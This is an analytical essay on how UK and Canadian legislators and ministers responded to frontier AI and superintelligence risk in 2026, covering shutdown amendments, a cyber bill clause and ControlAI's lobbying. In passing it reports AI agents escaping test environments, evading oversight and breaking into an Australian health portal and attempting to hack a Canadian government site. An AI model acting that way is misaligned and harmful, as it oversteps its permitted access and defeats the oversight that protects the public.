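The House of Lords returned to the subject more often. Lord Fairfax of Cameron, a Conservative, led a short debate on 8 January 2026 and called the advent of superintelligence the most pressing issue facing humanity. According to Parallel Parliament, he based his question on a warning from the head of MI5, the domestic security service, about "non-human, autonomous AI systems which may evade human oversight and control". This was a shrewd choice, since ministers can dismiss a campaign group more easily than their own security service. But MI5 was describing potential future risks and had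 not asked for a law.

On 26 January Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, a Labour peer, asked about superintelligent AI. According to Westminster Brief, the government replied that people still disagreed about how to define superintelligence and whether anyone could achieve it, and that the AI Security Institute was helping ministers to identify new risks. This describes the scientific debate fairly, but a government that is unsure whether superintelligence is possible may still want rules in case it is.

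Another Conservative, Lord Holmes of Richmond, wanted a broader law. He had already introduced his own AI regulation bill in the Lords in 2023 and again in 2025. In a debate on 4 June 2026, he asked ministers about the case for "a cross-sector AI regulation bill" (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Such a law would cover AI in banks, hospitals and job interviews as well as frontier AI. Ministers were therefore hearing demands for at least two bills, a narrow one for a few developers and a broad one for all sectors, and they could agree that the subject was important without choosing either.

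The parliamentary session for which Kyle had planned his comprehensive bill began in May. When peers asked about AI legislation again on 16 July, in an exchange published by Westminster Brief, the minister pointed to the AI Security Institute's work and to a "regulation for growth Bill", meant to make sure that regulation helps the economy benefit from AI, rather than to the kind of law the manifesto had promised.

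### The shutdown clause

With no AI bill to amend, supporters of regulation turned to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which ministers had introduced on 12 November 2025. It updates the security rules for essential services such as energy, health and drinking water. It also extends them to large data centres, firms that run other organisations' IT systems, and companies that control large electricity flows to smart appliances. A minister told the Lords that data centres above the bill's thresholds would count as essential services, according to Westminster Brief. Advanced models run in data centres, so legislators worried about AI could try to regulate it through the bill.

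PauseAI UK, which campaigns for a halt to frontier development, sent written evidence to the Commons committee examining the bill in February. Sobel then proposed a new clause giving ministers "last-resort" powers over data centres and AI models. Under the text in UK Parliament's *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (2026), an emergency would exist if the secretary of state had reasonable grounds to believe two things:

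1. Something had compromised the security or operation of at least one of the systems the bill protects.
2. An AI system used or deployed by a data centre had caused the problem or contributed to it, whether or not the AI was acting autonomously.

Ministers could then have ordered the data centre to shut down. The second condition was broader than the campaign around it suggested, since a criminal using an ordinary AI tool to break into a water company would have met the test for an emergency. The campaign emphasised superintelligence. Sobel told the Telegraph that superintelligent AI beyond human control "could rival a nuclear strike in the harm it inflicts", and ControlAI noted that the amendment could put the first definition of superintelligence into law.

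The clause was narrow in other ways. Ministers could have used the power only once they had grounds to believe that something had already gone wrong, not against a model that merely looked dangerous. A British order would also have done nothing about a model running abroad. If the OpenAI agent that got into Australia's Medicare portal in June had targeted a British health website instead, shutting down data centres in Britain would probably not have stopped it.

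The bill already included a more general power for ministers to direct regulated organisations to take specific steps against a cyber threat to national security. Ministers could therefore argue that Sobel's clause was unnecessary, at least for data centres large enough to fall under the bill. The clause would have stated explicitly that these steps could include switching off AI, which matters if officials have minutes to decide and a company's lawyers are objecting.

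The Commons finished with the bill in one day, 16 June. MPs voted on three amendments, rejecting by 255 votes to 77 one that would have required a strategy for reducing dependence on foreign technology, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). With margins like that, no backbencher could change the bill unless ministers agreed. The bill went to the Lords the next day without the shutdown power.

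Peers took up the complaint in the Lords' first full debate on the bill, on 14 July, saying it had an "AI-shaped hole in it" (Howse, 2026, *UK cyber bill ignores threats from AI, lawmakers warn*). Most of the year's AI incidents were not yet public then.

Baroness Kidron, a crossbencher, and the Liberal Democrat Lord Clement-Jones proposed an amendment to the *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025), for which UK Parliament lists the first Lords committee sittings as 1 and 3 September. It would have added "an AI product or service" to the bill's list of regulated digital services, which already included search engines. UK Parliament records that the two peers wanted to find out whether the list covered generative AI, including agents and large language models. Members often use amendments this way, to make a minister explain what a bill means. If the government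 had accepted this one, developers could have come under the bill directly, whoever their customers were.

Some peers also revived the idea of emergency shutdown powers. Kelly (2026), in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*, reported their call on 7 September, along with the reply that British firms also need to rely less on foreign technology. A country that depends on American models for its own services would hurt itself by switching them off, so it might hesitate to use the power.

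### Four days in September

On 7 September, Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told the Commons that frontier AI agents were increasingly able to act on their own. Sobel introduced his bill to ban superintelligence the next day. Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic the same day, so the bill came just as the subject was reaching a new audience. The government immediately said it would not support a ban but was exploring narrower measures.

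More than 70 MPs and peers wrote to Andy Burnham, the new prime minister, on 11 September. They asked him to back Sobel's bill and to use Britain's G20 presidency to pursue an international agreement, building "a coalition of the willing to tackle this national and international security threat". Labour, Conservative, Liberal Democrat and SNP politicians signed, including 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service, according to Stan. The government replied that the bill was not the right approach.

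The letter asked for much more than the 2025 statement, which Sobel says more than 125 parliamentarians had joined by then. Members who want binding rules do not necessarily want a ban, so it is unsurprising that fewer signed the letter. The organisers may also have had only a few days to collect names. Apart from Sobel, Stan names five signatories. Four sit in the Lords (Butler, Zac Goldsmith, Arlene Foster and Floella Benjamin), and the fifth is the Labour MP John McDonnell. Peers can lend a campaign experience and respectability, but they cannot vote on a bill like Sobel's in the Commons.

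The Commons set the bill's second reading, its first proper debate, for Friday 13 November. Bills introduced under the ten-minute rule wait behind those whose sponsors won a place in the annual ballot, and time usually runs out before MPs reach them. Press coverage shows no sign that MPs debated Sobel's bill that day or that it has moved forward since. Before introducing the bill, Sobel wrote in PoliticsHome that it would "compel the government to reckon with the threats on our doorstep", which is a more realistic aim for such a bill than becoming law.

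### What ministers offered in October

The narrower measures came on 12 October, in Narayan's written statement *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026). He told MPs that the government could not rely solely on AI companies to assess and manage the risks of their own products. The statement announced or confirmed several pieces of work:

- an urgent extension of a programme that uses frontier AI to find weaknesses in government software
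- plans for how the government should respond when AI agents cause serious harm
- possible changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, to cover the risk of losing control of AI as well as AI-driven cyberattacks
- research into using British expertise in hardware to check AI companies' claims about how they develop and run their systems

The software programme is the furthest along. Two pilots had found and dealt with 1,352 vulnerabilities in 548 code repositories across 18 departments. This makes the government's own systems harder to attack, whether by a foreign intelligence service or by an AI agent that has got out of a test environment, but the programme places no duty on AI developers.

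Ministers used "loss of control" in much the same sense as legislators do. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) describes it as a risk "where autonomous AI systems evade human oversight". It also says that a major incident involving agents could spread faster and wider than the emergencies governments normally prepare for.

Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary". He also told companies that they should not release a system if they could not adequately control its risks, though at the time he had no power to require this.

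### The clause of 19 October

A week later the government proposed its amendment to the cyber bill. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* gives the official purpose, which is to help the government understand how AI cyber incidents happen and stop them from happening again. That makes it sound like an accident investigation branch. Smith, writing in UnHerd as a critic of the clause, describes something more powerful. On her reading, the government could:

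- inspect AI companies
- test their platforms
- require developers to test their models
- impose sanctions on those that refused

The two descriptions are compatible. Officials investigating a plane crash need access to the wreckage and the manufacturer's records, and someone investigating an AI incident would need access to the model. But such powers can also be useful before an incident occurs.

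The clause can apply to companies abroad because of the customers they supply. The bill lets regulators designate a firm as a "critical supplier" if its failure could seriously disrupt an essential service. Smith gives the example of an energy company that uses an AI model, or builds its own tool on an open-weight one. The bill could then cover both the model and its developer.

Suppose an electricity company pays an American developer for AI agents to help manage its network. Officials have some leverage because the developer earns money from a contract in Britain. They could ask to test the agents and, if the developer refused, penalise it or press the electricity company to find another supplier.

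Enforcement would be much harder if the electricity company had downloaded a free Chinese model. The developer might not know that the company existed, and would have little reason to let a British inspector in. In practice the regulator would probably have to tell the electricity company to test the model itself or stop using it. The clause therefore covers developers anywhere in the world, but Britain could not make all of them obey it.

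The supplier route also leaves gaps that Kidron and Clement-Jones's wording might have closed. A chatbot that millions of people use at home but that no hospital or power station uses would seem to fall outside the clause, as might a model that a company is still testing. If the company also supplies an essential service with an older model, officials may have some authority over it, but whether they could examine the unreleased model would depend on rules that ministers have not yet written. Smith's account does not mention an emergency shutdown, which was the purpose of Sobel's amendment.

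Telecompaper reports a further change that would limit information sharing abroad to the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes countries. Britain could share information with the United States, where most of the developers are. Japan and South Korea are not on the list, although both have AI laws and officials who might want to know about a dangerous model.

### A week to read it

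Smith's main objection is that Parliament had almost no time to consider the government's amendment. She asked, "where is the democratic scrutiny?" The government put the amendment forward on a Monday, at the last stage when peers could make substantial changes, and she expected the following Monday, 26 October, to be the only real chance to examine it.

The timetable supports her. MPs had finished with the bill in June. The Lords Constitution Committee had reported on it on 1 July, and the committee that checks whether bills give ministers too much power to make rules had done so on 21 July, both about three months before the clause existed. The Commons still has to agree to anything the Lords add, but MPs usually deal with a long list of Lords amendments in about an hour. Narayan had said on 12 October that he would consider proposals with parliamentarians, technical experts and the operators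 of essential services, but seven days was a short time in which to do that.

She also worries about the clause's breadth. Britain has no company making general-purpose models, so it depends on American and Chinese ones, and she considers quick access to the best of them crucial for cybersecurity. Days before she wrote, somebody using OpenAI's tools had found a flaw in PHP, a programming language that experts think runs about 70% of websites. If developers decided that supplying a British power company was not worth an inspection, they might withhold their best models from the organisations that most need to find such flaws. Jonathan Reynolds later raised a more general version of this concern about access against a frontier AI law, but here it applies to his own government's clause.

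Ministers reply that the details will come later. The clause will need secondary legislation, meaning rules that ministers make under powers in an act, and they have promised to consult industry before making them. Companies should find this fairly reassuring, since they will see the actual duties before having to comply. It does less to address the complaint about democracy, because Parliament normally cannot amend secondary legislation and very rarely rejects it.

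Ministers still had some reason to act as they did. Peers had been complaining since July that the bill ignored AI, so only the clause's wording was unexpected. Judging by the last one, a separate AI bill could have taken years. A better compromise would have put the main limits in the clause itself, such as which developers it covers and when officials may inspect them, and left only the technical details for later.

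The bill does not appear to have become law by early December. Once it does, the consultation and the new rules will still take time, so developers probably won't have to do anything under the clause until well into 2027.

### Ben Lake's debate

Ben Lake, the Plaid Cymru MP for Ceredigion Preseli, secured what his supporters called the first debate in the Commons chamber on regulating advanced AI. Two Welsh news sites gave different dates for it. On 26 October, Mansfield (2026), in *Ben Lake to call for restrictions on advanced AI in Commons debate*, said it would take place that evening, while Davies (2026), in *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*, gave the date as Thursday 19 November.

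The later date is almost certainly right. Davies's article, updated on the morning of the 19th, quotes Lake as proud to lead the "first ever" such debate in the chamber, which he could hardly have said if he had already led one in October. It also describes the debate as Backbench Business, which a committee of backbenchers schedules, usually for Thursdays. The October debate presumably did not go ahead.

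Lake planned to ask for binding rules on the most powerful systems, limits on developing superintelligence, and British leadership of an international agreement through the G20. These are largely the requests in the September letter, but either Lake or the reporters had changed the wording. Mansfield wrote of "superintelligent AI" and Davies of "runaway machine intelligence", which stresses loss of control and avoids the argument about how clever a machine has to be.

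Some of the case for the debate was overstated. Davies wrote that AI agents had breached government systems in Australia and the United States, but only the Australian breach is confirmed. The claim to be first is also narrower than it sounds, because Mohamed's debate took place in Westminster Hall eleven months earlier. A debate in the main Commons chamber is more prominent and can end in a vote if the motion allows it, though a vote on a backbench motion doesn't bind the government.

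Both articles are previews, so neither gives the other parties' speeches or the minister's answer. The day before the debate, the Commons business committee had called for an AI Safety Bill in *Guardrails for growth*, so Lake could cite a committee with a Labour majority. None of this had visibly moved ministers towards a frontier law by 6 December, when Reynolds, speaking on the BBC, rejected compulsory testing.

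### Demands or incidents?

Ministers passed up a chance to add AI shutdown powers to the cyber bill in June, but by October they were adding AI powers of their own to it. In between, AI agents had broken into companies and an Australian government website, Britain had a new prime minister, Sobel had introduced his ban, and more than 70 parliamentarians had written to Burnham.

Narayan's own explanation points to the incidents. In the speech accompanying his October announcement, he said it was "likely, if not inevitable" that Britain would suffer an attack like the one on Australia's health system, according to Woollacott (2026), in *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. His written statement to MPs discusses agents acting beyond their instructions but mentions neither the letter nor Sobel's bill. That omission does not prove much, because a minister who has just rejected a ban has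 little reason to credit its supporters. But the plans for responding to rogue agents closely match what went wrong over the summer and do not match any prominent demand in the campaign.

The October clause is the best evidence that legislators influenced ministers. Before most of the incidents became public, peers had said that the cyber bill should cover AI and had drafted wording to do it. But it was the only suitable bill ministers had in Parliament, so they might have used it anyway once they decided to act. Most likely, the incidents persuaded ministers to act, and peers' complaints made the cyber bill the obvious place to do it.

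Another part of the October statement covered the AI Security Institute but answered neither. Narayan confirmed that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, after talks with developers and the US government. He said the aim was to keep the institute's access to models before release. Washington had put that access in doubt in September.

Burnham's plan to seek an AI agreement through the G20 is closer to what the letter asked for. Britain was due to hold the presidency anyway, but the government did not have to use it for AI. The signatories wanted to negotiate a prohibition at the G20, which Burnham's plan leaves out. Narayan's interest in verification hardware could prove more useful to them, because any treaty restricting superintelligence would need a way to check what is happening inside other countries' data centres. He has so far promised only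 to explore it.

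## Do cross-party coalitions change policy?

The campaign group ControlAI wrote both the Canadian and British statements on superintelligence and recruited the legislators who signed them. It wants an international ban, which neither government has agreed to seek. But both governments have talked more about losing control of AI since the summer of 2026, and ControlAI's campaigns may be one reason.

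### From a cold email to an amendment

ControlAI started in October 2023 and ran three quick campaigns, one of them against deepfakes, before narrowing its work to extinction risk at the end of 2024. Its staff then began contacting British legislators they had never met. The method has five steps:

1. Staff email a legislator and ask for a meeting.
2. They explain privately why superintelligence could cause human extinction.
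3. They ask the legislator to sign a short public statement.
4. They encourage signatories to give a speech, write an article or speak to the press.
5. They help with questions, amendments and bills.

*Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget* compares this to a company's sales funnel. Each step produces a number, so a new employee with no political experience can work on raising it. In Britain, for example, by ControlAI's count, legislators it had already briefed have made 21 public declarations about extinction risk or preventing superintelligence. ControlAI treats time spent promoting other subjects, such as job losses, as a failure.

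The signatures are also meant to create what ControlAI's *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* calls "common knowledge", meaning that each legislator knows that colleagues are worried too. A legislator who would feel foolish raising the risk of extinction alone may do it in a group of a hundred.

ControlAI had between nine and 15 full-time staff in 2025 and early 2026, about three of whom worked on British legislators. Miotti and colleagues want $50 million a year, which they think would give them roughly a 10% chance of securing an international ban on superintelligent AI. They put the chance at about 30% with $500 million. They say these odds come mostly from gut feeling, and a commenter on *$50 million a year for a 10% chance to ban ASI* asked why the second figure was 30% and not 3%. The plan lists the main obstacles, such as keeping public debate focused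 and getting major powers to take part, but gives no odds for any of them.

It is unclear who funds ControlAI now. In the United States it is a 501(c)(4), a type of non-profit that can lobby without a fixed limit and does not have to publish its donors' names. In Britain it is a non-profit but not a registered charity. It asks for gifts of $100,000 or more and is not set up to take small ones, so it probably depends on a few rich donors.

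By August 2026, ControlAI had briefed more than 400 legislators in the United States, Britain, Canada and Germany. In Britain, it briefed more than 150 parliamentarians and the prime minister's office. In Canada, Samuel Buteau, who writes as Ishual, has given most of the briefings. Between July 2025 and November 2026, he briefed more than 100 MPs and more than 20 senators, some more than once.

Germany is at a much earlier stage. ControlAI's German statement has one named supporter, the Social Democrat Matthias David Mieves. It says that protecting Germans from superintelligence must be a national security priority, but also that "Canada should negotiate" a ban, evidently an error left over from the Canadian version.

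### What 33 out of 120 means

ControlAI had briefed about 120 Canadian legislators by the time its statement had 33 supporters, a conversion rate of about 27.5%. But one signature covered all 21 Bloc Québécois MPs, so there were only 13 separate signatures, equal to about 11% of those briefed. By late November, ControlAI had briefed more than 135 legislators and had more than 40 supporters, or about 30%.

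In Britain, ControlAI reports a rate of 48.5%, counting only legislators who met its staff and did not already support the campaign at the time. The Canadian rate has neither restriction, so comparing the two is little help in judging which country's legislators are easier to persuade.

These rates don't measure influence. Legislators who accept a meeting about human extinction are probably more worried than those who ignore the email, and some would have signed a similar statement from anyone. A vaguer statement would attract more signatures without changing more minds. The rates also count every signature equally, although one future industry minister could matter more than 20 members who sign and forget about it.

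To measure its influence, ControlAI would need to know what similar legislators do without a briefing. It could find out fairly easily by contacting members in a random order, then comparing the speeches and votes of members it had briefed with those of members still waiting.

### An evaluation by allies

The most detailed attempt to judge the British campaign is *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, which lgonza and a co-author posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for people who want to do good as cost-effectively as possible. The post compares ControlAI with eight other British campaigns, including ones on climate change, Palestine and a referendum on EU membership. For each, it estimates how fast the campaign signed up supporters, how many staff it needed and what advantages it started with.

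ControlAI gathered 125 signatories in the 16 months to 5 May 2026, or about 94 a year and 31 for each member of staff working on Parliament. The evaluators ranked this among the fastest and most efficient campaigns they found. They noted that ControlAI started without insider founders, celebrity backers or existing public support, and they recommended that donors give it more money.

The ranking depends heavily on which legislators are counted. Thirty-two of the 125 sit in devolved legislatures, which cannot pass a UK-wide AI law. The other 93 are split almost evenly between the Commons and the Lords, so about 46 are MPs. Counting only MPs would also change the evaluation's own figures.

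| Campaign | MPs | Time | MPs per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big Ask (a climate law) | 412 | 3.5 years | 118 |
| People's Pledge (an EU referendum) | 87 | 1 year | 87 |
| ControlAI | about 46 | 16 months | about 35 |
| Zero Hour (a climate and nature bill) | 192 | 5.5 years | 35 |

On this count, ControlAI recruited MPs about as fast as Zero Hour, though it had three people working on Parliament and Zero Hour had one or two. ControlAI still did well, because its job was harder. MPs had been arguing about climate change and Europe for decades, while many had never heard of superintelligence. Signing ControlAI's statement is also a bigger commitment than signing an early day motion, as 412 MPs did for the Big Ask.

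Both evaluators belong to Torchbearer Community, a volunteer group that works with ControlAI and that some ControlAI staff helped found. The evaluators disclosed this and published their work so that others could criticise it. ControlAI had a chance to comment on the draft but does not seem to have published a separate reply.

The evaluation does not estimate what would have happened without ControlAI. The evaluators accept that some signatories might have reached similar views anyway, since AI was often in the news. They argue that ControlAI must have been the main cause because legislators had spoken out so strongly only in Britain. This is plausible but not conclusive, because Britain had hosted the first international AI safety summit in 2023, and its legislators may have been unusually receptive. Canada is better evidence, because legislators there published a similar statement less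 than a year after Buteau's first meeting.

### Why rival parties sign the same statement

Parties can work together more easily on a new subject, because they have not yet decided where they stand, and AI is still fairly new to parliaments. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (Chueri and Törnberg, 2026) studied 1,514,950 speeches given between January 2023 and April 2026 in 33 national parliaments, including those of Canada, Britain and the United States. A search for terms related to AI and automation, in many languages, found 19,411 speeches. A language model then picked out the 5,317 that concerned work and classified what each speaker thought AI would do and what governments should do about it. The model was not given the speaker's party. It agreed with a human coder on whether a speech was about AI and work in 97.8% of the 538 speeches they both classified.

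AI speeches rose from 1.06% of all substantive speeches in 2023 to 1.70% in early 2026. The share of AI speeches that dealt with work rose from 18% to 33.8%, so speeches about both AI and work made up only about 0.6% of the total in early 2026.

Party families raised AI about equally often but differed much more in what they said about it. About nine in ten radical-left speeches that took a clear view described AI as a threat to workers. Among liberal, conservative, Christian democratic and radical-right parties, 80–86% of such speeches described it as an opportunity. Social democrats mentioned threats and opportunities about equally often. Governing parties were also more positive about AI than opposition parties, even after Chueri and Törnberg controlled for party family, country and year.

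The study did not measure concern about extinction, and it covered only plenary debates in lower or single chambers. It therefore missed committee hearings and the House of Lords, where much of the discussion of superintelligence has taken place. But it helps explain why ControlAI avoids talking about jobs. A statement that AI threatens workers would sound left-wing in most parliaments, and many conservatives would refuse to sign it. Extinction would harm every party's voters equally, so no party has an obvious reason to reject a warning about it.

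The agreement may break down over a detailed bill. Chueri and Törnberg found that the main division was over whether governments should speed up AI or restrain it, and a ban on superintelligence would be a strong restraint. Conservatives have signed the Canadian and British statements, which ask for negotiations or unspecified rules, but no Republican has sponsored the Sanders–Casar bill, which would pause frontier development. The gap between government and opposition also fits Canada, where only three of the first 33 supporters were from the governing Liberals.

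### Three kinds of influence

A coalition could change policy by informing members, by making a strange-sounding worry respectable, or by threatening to defeat the government in a vote. Each should leave different evidence. Better-informed members would raise the subject soon after their briefings. If the worry became respectable, signatures would come faster as the list of signatories grew, and senior politicians would start using the campaign's language. A threat of defeat would lead to a rebellion, a close vote or a concession just before a vote.

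The incidents of 2026 are the main rival explanation. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026) dates the first escapes of OpenAI's agents to May, but the public did not hear about them until July, so the incidents cannot explain anything that happened in the first half of the year.

| | Before the July disclosures | After them |
|---|---|---|
| Canadian legislators | Hearings on superintelligence; the June statement | More signatures |
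| Canadian government | A national strategy that does not mention superintelligence | Money for LawZero; a proposed international stability board; the Paris Call |
| British legislators | 125 signatures; two Lords debates; a shutdown amendment | A bill to ban superintelligence; a letter to the prime minister |
| British government | No AI bill; no shutdown power in the cyber bill | An AI clause in the cyber bill; plans for rogue agents; a proposed G20 agreement |

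There is good evidence that ControlAI informed members. In Canada, the ethics committee began its AI study two months after Buteau's first meeting. The committee would probably have studied AI anyway, since the previous AI bill had died, but it might not have called so many witnesses who wanted to stop superintelligence. ControlAI or its staff also appeared before two Senate and two Commons committees. In Britain, Alex Sobel drafted the shutdown amendment with ControlAI's help, and 11 Labour, Conservative and Plaid Cymru MPs backed it four months before the first disclosures. Other things were also drawing attention to the subject at the time, including a bestselling book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, published in September 2025, but legislators also heard from ControlAI directly, as it arranged meetings with more than 100 of them in Canada.

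It is harder to say whether the campaign made the worry respectable. Buteau has said he wanted to start a "preference cascade", in which people who privately agree begin to speak up because others have. The British numbers do not show one. ControlAI recruited about 100 supporters in its first year and 25 in the next five months, and in September the total was still given only as more than 125. Its staff may have moved on to campaigning for the ban. More than 70 parliamentarians signed the September letter supporting the ban, which suggests asking for one no longer seemed eccentric at Westminster.

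However, the effect of the campaign became almost impossible to separate from that of the summer's incidents. The letter came three days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Riehl (2026), in *Are AI labs “gambling with our lives”?*, called him "yet another AI researcher" to issue such a warning, and his posts reached far more people than any briefing could. Campaigners also used the summer's events to make their case. Perrigo (2026), in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, linked the British and American bills to fears of AI escaping control, and Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, urged governments to act "instead of waiting for another warning shot".

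Ministers' language changed even later, in October and November. In Canada, the silence before July is more informative, because ControlAI had briefed more than a quarter of Parliament by June and the government's strategy still left out superintelligence.

There is almost no sign that the coalitions threatened a government's majority. Both governments can win votes in their elected chambers, and neither has faced a vote there on banning superintelligence. The British government's October clause is the most plausible exception, because peers had been asking for something similar and governments often accept part of a demand in the Lords to avoid losing a vote. But nobody has reported that ministers expected a defeat, and Kanishka Narayan instead cited the attack in Australia as the reason for the clause.

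Australia's government is also moving towards binding rules, although Australia is not among the countries where ControlAI says it has briefed legislators. An actual intrusion may therefore be enough to make a government act. The political scientist John Kingdon argued that advocates often have to keep a proposal ready until an event creates demand for it, and the British cyber bill fits that pattern.

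In Canada, the effects of different events are especially hard to separate. Global News' *An AI agent tried to hack Canadian government website, researchers say* (2026) reported that Transluce told the government about the attempted hack on 28 September, the day before Mark Carney promised action on AI safety. His promise also followed the news reports about Tumbler Ridge, and neither event was related to the June statement.

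### How backbench proposals become law

A private member's bill is unlikely to ban superintelligence. In Britain, 24 of well over a hundred such bills became law in the 2022–23 session, an unusually high number, and all 24 had the government's support. Ten-minute bills like Sobel's are much less likely than average to pass. In Canada, members of the Commons introduced more than 200 private members' bills in the Parliament that ended in 2025, and roughly ten became law.

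Backbenchers have a better chance of changing policy if they persuade ministers to adopt their idea. The best British precedent is the Big Ask, a campaign that Friends of the Earth launched in May 2005 with the musician Thom Yorke. It called for a law requiring governments to cut carbon emissions every year, which no country had. MPs from the three main parties had already presented a bill to do this, but it did not pass.

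The campaign then persuaded about 200,000 people to write to their MPs and brought more than 100 organisations into a coalition. In all, 412 MPs (64% of the Commons) signed an early day motion supporting a climate law. David Cameron, then the Conservative leader, publicly backed a bill in September 2006, and the Labour government included one in its programme that November. It became the Climate Change Act in 2008.

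The Big Ask had much more support than ControlAI has now. A majority of British MPs signed on to it, while only about 7% have signed on to ControlAI's campaign, along with a slightly larger share of Canadian MPs. Voters also pressured their own MPs over the Big Ask. ControlAI's British subscribers have sent more than 10,000 emails, but the evaluators attribute only five to ten signatures to them. Most importantly, Cameron's support for the Big Ask meant that Labour could lose votes by doing nothing. No leader of a main opposition party in Britain or Canada has supported a ban on superintelligence.

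The climate bill may also have had causes other than the Big Ask. Scientists' warnings had been getting stronger, and a government-commissioned review of the economics of climate change came out just before ministers announced the bill. So even in this case, nobody can say exactly how much the signatures mattered.

### What critics say

One criticism is that the statements call for too little. The British statement's demand for "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems" could mean anything from incident reporting to a ban. A legislator who signed it could support a law like California's, which lets companies keep trying to build superintelligence. ControlAI can reply that the statement is only the first step, and that the group has since written a detailed bill. This is a reasonable defence as long as the campaign does not present all 125 signatories as supporters of that bill.

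Critics can also object that one group supplies too much of what legislators hear. ControlAI gives the briefings, writes the statement, helps to draft amendments and sends witnesses to committees. An MP might never meet a researcher who takes AI risk seriously but thinks a ban is the wrong answer. One such critic, commenting on *The Spectre Haunting the AI Safety Community*, said it was still unclear whether campaigning for a moratorium works better than supporting Britain's AI Security Institute and improved testing.

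ControlAI's defenders reply that ministers mostly hear from the AI industry. The evaluators found at least 530 documented meetings about AI between British ministers and the industry from late 2024 to the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI. They caution that ministers are supposed to meet companies and that these figures leave out meetings with backbenchers. The imbalance is a good reason for campaigners to brief legislators, but their briefings can still leave things out. Committees can partly make up for these gaps by choosing some witnesses who disagree about the risk.

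A deeper disagreement is about why governments have not acted. Miotti and colleagues think the main obstacle is ignorance, because nobody wants to die and most legislators have never had the danger explained to them. A commenter on *$50 million a year for a 10% chance to ban ASI* objected to the plan by citing "mistake vs conflict theory", which distinguishes political failures caused by misunderstanding from those caused by opposed interests. If AI companies and governments expect to gain from continuing, more briefings will not be enough. ControlAI's record supports both views. Almost half of the undecided British legislators it met signed, but ministers who had heard the same warnings still worried about investment and access to American models.

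Signing a statement does not give anyone the power to pass a law, and the ministers who could introduce one do not normally sign. But a legislator who signs may later introduce a bill. When ControlAI began, the evaluators could find only one sitting legislator anywhere who had signed a statement on extinction risk from AI. This was Ted Lieu, who signed in May 2023. Three years later, he introduced the AI Kill Switch Act within days of OpenAI's disclosure. He had been interested in AI for years, so the signature probably did not cause the bill, but he was ready to act when the incident happened.
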